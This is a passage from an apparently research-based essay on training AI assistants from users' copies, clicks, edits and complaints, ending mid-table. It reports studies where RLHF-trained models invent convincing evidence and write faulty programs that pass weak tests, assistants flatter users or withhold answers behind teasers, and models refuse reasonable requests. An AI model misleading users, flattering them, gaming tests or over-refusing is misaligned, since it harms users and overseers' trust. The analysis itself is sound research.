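More recently, Tong Wang and K. Sudhir of Yale used Upworthy's headline tests to train a model to win clicks without clickbait. Sudhir presented the work as *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (2026). According to OODA Loop's *When AI Learns the Why, It Becomes Smarter and More Responsible*, they found that training a model only on which headlines won could lead to bad outcomes, while a model that also learned why headlines succeeded avoided clickbait and wrote more engaging headlines. If so, learning from clicks doesn't have to produce clickbait, although a headline can avoid the style and still be wrong.

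*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses a scorer that penalises clickbait and a second model that encourages engaging features. The researchers created clickbait examples by having GPT-4o-mini exaggerate neutral headlines while keeping their factual content. The scorer therefore learns to recognise exaggeration, but these examples don't train it to penalise a calm headline that gets the facts wrong.

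### Teasers at the end of chat answers

Chatbots sometimes end an answer with a teaser for the next one, much like a headline. In its *Model Release Notes* for 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model at the time, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". OpenAI's examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

The notes show that OpenAI considered such phrases common enough to reduce. They give no cause and don't mention a reward for clicks or continued conversation. The phrases could also come from paid annotators, who may like offers of further help, or from the web text that models learn from, which is full of teasers. An update on 3 March was meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversations, and ending with an offer is one way to do that, but OpenAI doesn't connect the two changes.

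The examples also differ in how they affect the user. With "If you want, I can turn this into an email", users know what they would get and can decline. "I can tell you three things that would lower your bill" withholds information that probably belonged in the answer. An accuracy check would miss this problem because nothing in the answer is false. A developer would have to judge whether the next answer contained something the user needed in the first.

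Rewarding a response when the user sends another message would favour both endings. Rewarding it when the user copies text from it could discourage the offer, because it would favour an answer that includes the email from the start, whether or not the user wanted one.

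## Candid answers that leave nothing to copy

The argument's fourth premise is that favouring responses people act on reduces correctness or candour. Apparently nobody has published a study measuring a model's candour before and after training on what real users copy or click. The available evidence covers people's ratings, reward models' scores and what people did with doubtful answers in experiments. People's ratings sometimes don't match their behaviour.

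The equation from Wang and colleagues implies that the log contains a copy only if the user is both satisfied and inclined to copy. The table applies this condition to five kinds of candid answer and includes a column for clicks. Its entries are inferred rather than measured.

| Candid answer | What a satisfied user does | Copy log | Click log |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Asks someone else | Nothing | A click, if the answer links to a better source |
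| "Probably X, but check" | Checks X | A copy later, or none | Perhaps more clicks on sources |
| A clarifying question | Types a reply | Nothing for the question | Nothing, unless the choices are buttons |
| "Don't do this" | Drops the plan | Nothing | Perhaps a click on an explanation |
| A refusal | Accepts it or looks elsewhere | Nothing | A click, if the refusal links to help |

Candid answers could score better on clicks than on copies, because an answer that admits its limits may lead people to click through to a source. A developer who rewarded those clicks might even end up with a model that hedges too much.

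### Admitting ignorance

Under a reward based only on copies, "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess. Researchers who want models to decline rather than guess therefore penalise wrong answers, much as Cursor Tab's example reward penalises rejected suggestions. *TIAR* (2026) describes a common scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Answering then has a positive average reward only if the model is right more than half the time.

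The size of the penalty for a wrong answer matters a great deal. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". When the model answered, it was right about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, answering and declining have the same average reward when the penalty is about 2.34.

With a penalty a quarter of that size, the model declined only 1% of test problems in one run and 3% in another. With a penalty four times that size, it declined at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. A copy reward has no penalty, so it would encourage a model to rarely decline. But the experiment also shows that punishing mistakes heavily isn't enough to make a model honest about its limits.

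Much stronger models also almost never declined to answer in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), even as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100. The paper tested 11 leading models on maths, medicine and science questions, told them the penalty and asked them to maximise their expected score. It changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show how the models would behave after training with such a penalty.

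People's ratings would give a developer little reason to change this. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions with true or deliberately false answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Most participants also saw either two or four replies saying the AI was unable to answer. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then admissions of inability, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

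On a scale from 1 to 5, unexplained admissions scored about 1.2. Adding a brief reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when a participant saw only two such admissions, but the increase was not significant when there were four. The AI's caution also didn't lead participants to rate its other answers as more accurate.

These ratings measured satisfaction, and a false answer couldn't harm anyone in the experiment. The questions also all had known answers, so admitting ignorance was never the best response. People may be more grateful for that admission when a false answer could lead to a wrong dose or a failed deployment.

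### Expressing doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied what people do when an assistant sounds unsure. In an imagined game, 25 participants saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an assistant's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt.

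Another 25 people played 50 rounds with full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. The assistant sounded confident when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. Participants made the right choice 97% of the time, though the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. The doubtful wording helped people avoid relying on wrong answers. If relying on an answer meant copying it, a reward based on copies would count it as a failure each time someone was right not to rely on an answer.

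Reward models strongly penalize doubtful wording. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from 2023 on short openings and found average scores of 4.03 for plain ones, 0.82 for emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain") and −1.86 for doubtful ones. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain opening would beat a doubtful one in more than 99% of comparisons.

The human preferences in the reward model's training data were much weaker. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The reward model may have exaggerated a small pattern, as reward models seem to do with jargon. But openings without an answer are unusual, so the reward model's scores for them may not be typical.

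Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model along with four newer ones, using complete answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this opening than with it. When only the correct answer had the opening, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

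An ideal reward model would favour doubt when the answer is wrong and confidence when it is right. After Fein and colleagues removed the internal component associated with doubt, all five models moved in that direction, preferring plain wording on questions where they could identify the right answer and doubtful wording where they couldn't.

Confident wording also makes errors harder for people to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a sample. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter.

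Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of quality and ratings of assertiveness, though better answers may sound more assertive. If people copy what they believe to be accurate, they should also copy confidently worded answers more often, but the study measured only judgements, not copying.

### Asking a question first

A reward for copied responses gives a clarifying question no credit, even when the question leads to a better answer. Meta found the same problem with thumbs-up. Suppose a guess at an ambiguous request satisfies 60% of users, and an answer given after a clarifying question satisfies 90%. If every satisfied user copies the answer, the guess scores 0.6 on average and the question scores 0. If the developer instead credited the question with a copy later in the conversation, asking would score higher than guessing as long as fewer than a third of users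 left without replying.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found signs that preference training discourages questions. In one widely used set of synthetic preferences, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The researchers also examined models that others had trained on human preferences. On average, these models were less likely than before that training to clarify, ask follow-up questions or acknowledge what the other person had said.

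The researchers' evidence about clarifying questions is weaker. When they trained a Mistral model themselves, the share of its replies with a clarifying question rose from 0.47% to 0.93%, a difference that could be chance. Human supporters in the same conversations asked one in about 3% of replies. Training made the model worse at asking where the humans did, but it had rarely asked to begin with.

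According to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), models still rarely ask clarifying questions in practice. Training can help, but models tend to stop asking too early. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that models trained with simulated users produced better results by asking questions. When the models decided how many questions to ask, they got fewer answers from the user than under a fixed schedule, about two fewer for a model trained with patient users and about five fewer for one trained with impatient users.

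A reward for correct answers can discourage questions too. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a user meant, and each question reduced its reward. Before training, its questions didn't make it more accurate, so it would have received more reward by never asking. In one reinforcement-learning run, the model learned to ask but stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of training, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

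Models can also ask too many questions, as Cursor's Composer did to avoid penalties for bad edits. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions in emotional-support conversations, the share of its replies with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that asking more questions didn't consistently lead to more success, and that users could answer a smaller proportion of them. Some of the questions that a copy reward would eliminate are therefore not worth asking.

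Rewarding useful questions doesn't necessarily make a model ask constantly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained a model with a reward for questions that gained information. On two sets of ordinary factual questions, the model asked for clarification only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, far less than on the ambiguous requests it had trained on.

### Objecting and refusing

People rate an assistant that disagrees with them lower, but they don't necessarily use it less. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one without special instructions, an "objective" one instructed to disagree when it saw a reason to, and two instructed to be flattering. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, and the more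 flattering of the other two 8.7%.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model. They also found it less respectful. But the conversations didn't differ significantly in length (3.6 exchanges with the objective version and 3.4 with the ordinary one).

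Another 198 people wrote emails and revised them after getting feedback from an assistant. With the objective version of the assistant, they added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 with the mildly flattering version, though the finished emails were no better. The assistant could comment on the emails but not write them, so people had little to paste, and a copy log could not have shown which version's advice they used most.

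The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement. The participants were also discussing opinions or routine emails, and someone about to lose a company's backups has more reason to welcome an objection.

Some people prefer to be challenged. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. A majority (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. People who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A reward averaged over all users would favour the majority's choice, even for people who wanted something else.

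Refusals probably lose even more approval than objections. Hosking and colleagues had crowd workers check answers for ten kinds of fault, and refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, by much more than a factual error. Justified refusals can also annoy people. *WildReward* (2026) built a reward model from users' reactions in real conversations, so it added a step in which a language model identified refusals of harmful requests.

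Meta likewise used a separate safety reward to offset the low scores its heart model gave to refusals. This may make refusals the best protected of the five kinds of candid answer. A check for harmful requests wouldn't protect an objection to a harmless but bad plan, such as storing a backup on the same disk as the original.

### A warning above the code

Many responses contain both candid advice and something to copy. Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a command that removes duplicate customer records. The response warns that the deletion is permanent, recommends backing up the table first, and then gives the corrected command in a code block. The user backs up the table, then copies the command and runs it.

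The warning may have been the most valuable part of the response, but the log would contain the same single copy without it. If both versions always earn the same reward, the formula from the first section leaves the share of responses with a warning unchanged. The model could therefore drop the warning without losing any reward, and even a small penalty for length would make the shorter version score higher.

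A warning can also lower the reward by persuading users not to copy a command. Suppose that 50% of users copy the command when there is no warning, and that a tenth of them would decide against it after reading one. The copy rate with a warning is then 45%. If half of the responses start out with a warning and β is 0.1, training reduces that share to 38%. A second round that starts from the resulting model reduces it to 27%.

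Logging which part of a response the user copied would reveal the problem, but the effect on training would depend on how the developer scores the rest.

| Scoring rule | Reward for the command | Reward for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| A copy credits the whole response | Positive | Positive, but the command would earn as much alone |
| A copy credits only the copied text | Positive | Zero |
| Uncopied text counts as rejected | Positive | Negative |

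The last rule would be worse than not knowing which part the user copied, because it would penalise nearly every warning. Crediting only the copied text is safer if the developer uses another reward to judge the rest. The model could earn credit for a warning by writing it as a comment inside the code block. A colleague might then see the warning later beside the command, but this could also fill code with unnecessary comments, as happened with an early version of GitHub's completion model.

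Mouse movements might show that someone had stopped to read the warning. In Chang and colleagues' reward model, mouse and gaze data were more important than response length. But mouse movements tracked gaze only weakly on short responses, and a warning is often a single line. A pause also doesn't show whether the reader found the warning useful.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Training on approval may also make wrong answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. One reward for the passage questions came from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot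 study.

People then judged answers the models gave before and after training. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. Training hardly improved the answers, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for the passage questions and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tried.

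Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with this experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The software had shortened the passages so much that the model couldn't have known the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward model didn't see the passages at all. When they used the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

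This undermines the study as evidence about ordinary training, though the critics repeated only one of its three experiments and none of its tests with people. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real judges can't check everything.

That limitation is closer to copying than to careful annotation, because someone who pastes a command before running it may have no more information about whether it works than the reward model had about the passage. But when the critics withheld the text again with their newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance as its reward rose, rather than falling. A reward that can't detect errors does little to encourage accuracy, but a model trained on it won't necessarily learn to mislead.

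### When mistakes come to light

Penalising copied answers that later fail would make guessing less profitable. Suppose that everyone copies a guess before testing it, and that a copy earns 1 unless a failure comes to light, in which case the response earns −b. If p is the chance that the guess is right and d is the chance that a wrong guess is found out, the average reward for guessing is

$$1-(1-p)\,d\,(1+b)$$

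Answering "I don't know" gets a reward of 0. If b is 1 and every mistake is caught, guessing has a higher expected reward only when the model is right more than half the time. If only half of the mistakes are caught, the formula reduces to p, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of being right. The penalty could therefore encourage candour where most mistakes are caught and still encourage bluffing where most aren't.

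People may keep trusting a confident assistant even when they learn of its mistakes immediately. Zhou and colleagues repeated their game with an assistant that sounded sure of five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants still got feedback after every round. In those rounds, they relied on 81% of the confident answers, including 73% of the wrong ones. In the early rounds with the well-calibrated assistant, participants relied on 94% of the confident answers.

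The bluffing did lasting harm. Although the assistant's wording matched its accuracy for the remaining 30 rounds, participants made the right choice only 86% of the time. When the assistant had instead been too doubtful in the early rounds, participants recovered and chose correctly 98% of the time. A reward based on how well people did over the whole game would have penalised the overconfident assistant, but one given for each decision to rely on it would have rewarded nearly three-quarters of its confident mistakes.

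## Ways to separate use from quality

Before using copying as a training signal, a developer has to work out how many users were satisfied but copied nothing. Wang and colleagues try to infer this from the copy log with their ImplicitRM method. Other remedies add information missing from the log, such as users' edits, complaints and reading behaviour, or an independent check of the answer.

### How ImplicitRM works

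ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks. One estimates s, the probability that a response satisfies the user, and the other estimates p, the action propensity. Both take a frozen language model's internal representation of the prompt and response as input. After training, the developer keeps the first network as the reward model.

In each training step, the networks first estimate s and p for a batch of responses. The method then uses these estimates to sort users into the four groups described earlier. It treats everyone who copied as satisfied and inclined to copy. For someone who didn't copy, the probabilities are

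$$P(\text{satisfied, passive})=\frac{s(1-p)}{1-sp},\qquad P(\text{dissatisfied, active})=\frac{(1-s)p}{1-sp}$$

$$P(\text{dissatisfied, passive})=\frac{(1-s)(1-p)}{1-sp}$$

(The paper adds a tiny constant to each fraction to keep the arithmetic stable.)

Finally, the method updates both networks to match these groups. Let w be the probability that the user was satisfied, which is 1 after a copy and the first fraction otherwise. Let v be the probability that the user was inclined to copy, which is 1 after a copy and the second fraction otherwise. The two losses, averaged over all responses, are

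$$L_{\text{satisfaction}}=-\big[w\log s+(1-w)\log(1-s)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{propensity}}=-\big[v\log p+(1-v)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The method holds w and v fixed during the update, then recalculates them for the next step.

With correct estimates of s and p, the method would count 90 of 100 users as satisfied with answer B, the explanation of the flawed backup plan. The simple labelling would count only the nine who copied.

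### Results on simulated copies

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that a reward model explained, for each of the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used to simulate copying. The best rival method differed on each dataset.

| Dataset | What the ratings measure | Simple labelling | Best rival | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
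| UltraFeedback | Overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The improvement over simple labelling is large, but over the best rival method it is only three to five points. Most of the stronger rival methods assume that every satisfied user is equally likely to act, and the simulation made that assumption nearly true. The researchers split the ratings at the median, counted the upper part as satisfied, and chose at random which satisfied cases would produce a copy. A good answer was equally likely to be copied whether it was a script or an explanation, so the simulation left out the difference in propensity that causes the problem in the backup example.

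When propensity is constant, copy rates already rank answers correctly. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the general rule that the true probability equals the observed rate divided by a constant. The simple labelling therefore gets only the scale wrong, which R² penalises.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of all answers satisfy users, a model can identify exactly which ones, and half of the satisfied users copy. A model trained with the simple labelling predicts 0.5 for each good answer and 0 for each bad one, giving an R² of 0.50. If ImplicitRM can't separate satisfaction from propensity and both its networks produce the same estimate, that estimate is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71, for good answers. R² rises to 0.83, although the two models rank the answers identically.

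A better R² is therefore weak evidence that the method has separated satisfaction from propensity. Wang and colleagues also froze the propensity network during training, which reduced R² on HelpSteer from 0.31 to 0.22. They take this as a sign that propensity varied between responses. But in their simulation, propensity varied only between satisfied and dissatisfied users, and dissatisfied users never copied. R² may have fallen just because the frozen network had the wrong value.

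The results on language models are harder to explain by scale alone. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using reward models trained on the safety data. On one set of harmful requests, 84% of its responses were safe with the simple labelling and 93% with ImplicitRM. The training algorithm, GRPO, usually rescales the rewards for each prompt, so ImplicitRM's reward model probably also ranked answers better.

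However, the judge in these tests counted any refusal as safe, and the paper doesn't report whether the model also refused harmless requests. The simulation also made refusals as likely to be copied as any other safe answer. Real users have little reason to copy a refusal, and Meta found that they seldom give one a heart.

### Why copies alone can't identify propensity

ImplicitRM has a more basic problem, which is that its equations are symmetric in satisfaction (s) and propensity (p). Swapping the two turns the probability of "satisfied, passive" into that of "dissatisfied, active", and each loss into the other. Every solution therefore has a counterpart that fits the log equally well, in which the network meant to estimate satisfaction estimates propensity instead.

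The problem extends beyond swapping, because for any one response the equations determine only the product of s and p. The table shows three estimates for answer B when 9 of 100 users copied it.

| Estimated satisfaction | Estimated propensity | Predicted copy rate | Non-copiers counted as satisfied | Satisfaction after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81 of 91 | 90% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 21 of 91 | 30% |
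| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1 of 91 | 10% |

More training on the same log would reproduce each estimate, so it would not correct a wrong one. Training the networks on many responses together rules out some combinations, but it doesn't show which network is which.

Nothing in the paper's appendix determines which network learns satisfaction and which learns propensity. The two networks have the same input and the same design, with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the independence assumptions in the proof apply equally to satisfaction and propensity. The default input comes from FsfairX, a reward model trained on human preferences, so it probably carries information about quality, but both networks receive it. The starting values or some undescribed detail of the code might have favoured the right solution in the experiments, but a developer couldn't count on that with real users.

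Wang and colleagues prove that their satisfaction loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss calculated from users' true satisfaction. But the proof requires correct group probabilities, which the method calculates from its own estimates of s and p. A developer who had the correct probabilities would also know how satisfied users were.

The method also gives full credit to every copy, including copies of broken commands, and no estimate of propensity changes that.

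Bekker and Davis studied the wider problem of learning from some known positive examples and many unlabelled ones. They call this problem "ill-defined" when the propensity is unknown, because an unlabelled example may be unlikely to be positive or just unlikely to get a label. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) states that learning in that case needs additional assumptions.

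Bekker and Davis propose assuming that propensity depends only on a few known features and that, for every combination of those features, some examples are certainly positive. For copying, a developer might assume that propensity depends only on whether the answer is a script or an explanation, and that the best answers of each kind satisfy everyone. The highest copy rate for each kind would then equal its propensity.

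If the best scripts have a copy rate of 50% and the best explanations 10%, dividing the copy rates of A and B by these figures gives the correct satisfaction rates, 60% for A and 90% for B. But if the best scripts satisfy only 80% of users, their copy rate is 40%, and the method overestimates A's satisfaction rate at 75%. The method assumes that the best responses of each type satisfy every user, which can't be checked from the log.

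### Randomising the format

Search engines can obtain the missing information by moving results around. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a common model in which the probability of a click depends on a position effect θ and a page's relevance γ:

$$P(\text{click})=\sigma(\theta_{\text{position}}+\gamma_{\text{page}})$$

If a page always appears first, adding 1 to the position effect and subtracting 1 from the page's relevance changes no prediction. But if the engine sometimes shows the same page second, its relevance is the same in both places, so the position effect has to account for the difference in clicks. Swaps only need to link all the positions in a chain, such as first with second and second with third, so not every page has to appear in every position.

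Hager and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with a million search sessions. A model with a separate relevance score for each page couldn't recover the position effects from a fixed ranking, but it could once the simulated engine shuffled some rankings.

A developer can measure how format affects copying by randomly showing an assistant's users the same content as prose, a list or a code block. Suppose users copy a set of instructions 9% of the time as prose, 18% as a list and 36% as a code block. If the instructions satisfy users equally in each format, users' propensities to copy the three formats are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4. The developer could then divide copy rates by these numbers before comparing answers in different formats.

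The comparison with search is imperfect because moving a link doesn't change the page behind it, whereas putting instructions in a numbered list may improve them. Some of the extra copies would then reflect a better answer. To measure this, the developer could ask a random sample of users in each group whether the answer worked for them.

Randomising the format is also limited because some content can't change format. A developer can put a draft email in a code block, but can't turn an objection to a backup plan into a backup script. Randomising would measure the effect of the code block, not the effect of offering a script instead of an objection.

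For that comparison, the developer needs ratings from a random sample of people who received each kind of answer, including those who copied nothing. If 90% of the sample were satisfied with objections and 9% of all users copied them, the propensity is 10%. Bekker and Davis mention labelling a small random sample for the simpler case of constant propensity. The responses may not be a random sample, though, because many users would ignore the survey, as the experience of social media companies suggests.

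Natural variation in the format of logged responses may not be enough to replace an experiment. Hager and colleagues show that a search model can learn position effects without swaps if similar pages appear in different positions. They also find that the old ranking system can distort the estimates when the new model misses something that affected both the ranking and the clicks. The same problem could arise with an assistant that remembers a user's work and offers code mainly to people who are about to run it. A reward model without access to that memory would attribute their extra copying to the code block.

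Random assignment has precedents in research on assistants. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. The researchers randomly matched the questions with eight types of response, which differed in features such as correctness and the presence of sources or an explanation. They recorded clicks on sources, follow-up questions and the accuracy of participants' own answers. Adding a Copy button to such an experiment would show whether people copy false answers less often than true ones.

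Chang and colleagues randomly told their language models to reply in bullet points, and found that this instruction did not help predict which answer users preferred. This is weak evidence against a format effect because the study didn't test copying, and the instruction may have applied to both answers in a pair, in which case it couldn't explain a preference between them.

### Learning from users' edits

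An edit contains more information than a copy because it shows what the user wanted instead. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treat each edited text as better than the model's draft. The user doesn't have to produce a perfect answer. If R is the user's true reward, y the draft, ȳ the edited version and y* the best possible response, a useful edit satisfies

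$$R(\bar{y})-R(y)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big[R(y^{*})-R(y)\big]$$

where α is the fraction of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. A smaller α means slower learning, but the method doesn't need to know its value.

The model writes a draft, the user improves it, and direct preference optimisation makes the improved version more likely relative to the draft. Both texts answer the same prompt, so the difference between them can't be due to the prompt.

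Tucker and colleagues simulated the users with a stronger "expert" model. In one version, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of each draft, and rewriting even five tokens was enough for the model to improve. In another, the expert supplied a response that was only slightly better. GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained this way to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on simulated choices between two of its own drafts. On a general assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%.

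The method also tolerated mistakes. The researchers let the expert sometimes make a response worse. Late in training, more than 35% of the edits to summaries did so, yet the win rate hardly changed. But these errors occurred when the expert failed to find an improvement. Real users may make the same error repeatedly, such as by deleting every warning before they paste text into a document. If the developer treats the shortened text as the better answer, the model will learn to leave warnings out.

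*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares three ways to train a model on edits: imitating the edited text, treating it as preferable to the draft, and rewarding drafts that receive fewer edits. The third is the riskiest for separating use from quality, because an answer that someone ignores also receives no edits. This work used simulated users as well.

Edits help most with drafts and code, where users have a reason to change the text. Few people rewrite an explanation they have understood or an objection they have accepted. A developer relying on edits would therefore learn how to write a better script, but not when to give an explanation instead.

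### Learning from follow-up messages

People can complain about any kind of answer, including one with nothing to copy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined feedback in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from the website that became Arena, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

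Detecting that feedback automatically was difficult. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every user message in a set of conversations, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct.

Praise was a poor guide to good behaviour. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise models that complied with inappropriate requests, and some praise encouraged a model after a *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to get around the model's safety training.

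The researchers therefore focused on complaints. They took 20,000 conversations from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the user's original message alone or from that message plus the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they used a method that only encourages praised answers and discourages criticised ones. The table shows results for the WildChat data on two tests, MT-Bench (80 short questions) and WildBench (longer, harder questions).

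| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism only | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

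Using the content of complaints gave the best scores on the short questions, but on the hard questions it gave worse scores than ignoring that content. Much of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, since new answers to random messages also helped considerably. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

The usefulness of complaints also depends on what users notice. A missing label on a chart will prompt a complaint, but a missing warning about deleted data probably won't until the data are gone. A lack of complaints is therefore as ambiguous as a lack of copying in a copy log.

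### Learning from how people read

Nearly everyone who uses an answer has to read it, so reading behaviour could provide evidence about answers that people never copy. In the study by Chang and colleagues, users tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and to read more of it. The reward model that used both mouse movements and gaze was 64% accurate, compared with 63% for the mouse alone and 61% for gaze alone. The small difference between the first two matters because ordinary products can record mouse movements but not gaze.

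The researchers used these predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10 and compared each trained model with its earlier version. Predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that added mouse movements improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze as well reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy. The mouse-trained models also wrote shorter answers than before, so length doesn't explain their advantage.

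The evaluation may have favoured actionable answers. The instructions told GPT-4.1-mini to judge helpfulness by which response was "more ready to use", and one of the sample judgements criticised an answer for lacking "actionable syntax". In a small check that did not depend on those examples, human judges assessed one model's answers to 30 prompts. They found the answers more relevant after training with both mouse and gaze, but the changes in accuracy and informativeness were too small to distinguish from chance.

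A reward model based on reading behaviour also has a practical limit, because it can't score an answer without a record of someone reading it. The researchers note that each round of training would require showing new answers to users. The participants also asked about unfamiliar topics from Wikipedia, where they would have missed most errors, and someone who doesn't notice an error may read a confident false answer to the end.

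### Removing format preferences from the reward model

A developer can also change the reward model instead of the feedback. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, describe CIRM, a method that requires no retraining. They gave a reward model 500 examples and looked for neurons (internal units) whose activity rose or fell with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values so that they no longer respond to the feature.

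In one example, FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One was long and had bold text but included a made-up "autumn hormone", and the other was short and correct. FsfairX scored the false one 0.016 points higher, but with CIRM it scored the correct one 0.063 points higher.

The average effects were small. When the better of two answers was the shorter one, FsfairX identified it 77.9% of the time without CIRM and 78.0% with it. Subtracting points for length raised the figure to 85.1%, although it made FsfairX slightly worse when the longer answer was better. CIRM did more for another reward model, GRM. It altered about 1.7% of GRM's neurons, compared with less than 0.1% of FsfairX's. A Llama model trained on GRM's choices won 41.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval with CIRM and 37.5% without it, after adjustment for length.

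CIRM did little to reduce the use of bold text. A Gemma model averaged 14.8 bold markers per answer before training, 18.6 after training on FsfairX's choices, and 18.4 with CIRM.

Shinoda and colleagues left lists for future work and did not test code blocks. Extending the method to code could cause new errors, because neurons that respond to code blocks may also help the reward model recognise a good program. A reward model that could no longer detect code might fail to reward a script when the user needed one. CIRM also changes only how the reward model scores responses, so it doesn't show how many people were satisfied without copying.

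### Checking correctness before counting copies

The autumn hormone would fail a factual check however well the answer was formatted. A developer could use copies only to choose among answers that pass such a check. For example, an answer that fails could score 0, and one that passes could score 1 plus its predicted copy rate. Since a copy rate can't be negative, no failed answer could outscore one that passed. A weighted sum, like the one Meta used for hearts, helpfulness and safety, doesn't guarantee this, because popularity can outweigh an error.

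How well this works depends on what the check covers. The table applies two possible checks to the backup example and adds an invented third answer that contains a fatal typing error.

| Answer | Copies only | Check that any script runs | Check that the backup would survive a disk failure |
|---|---|---|---|
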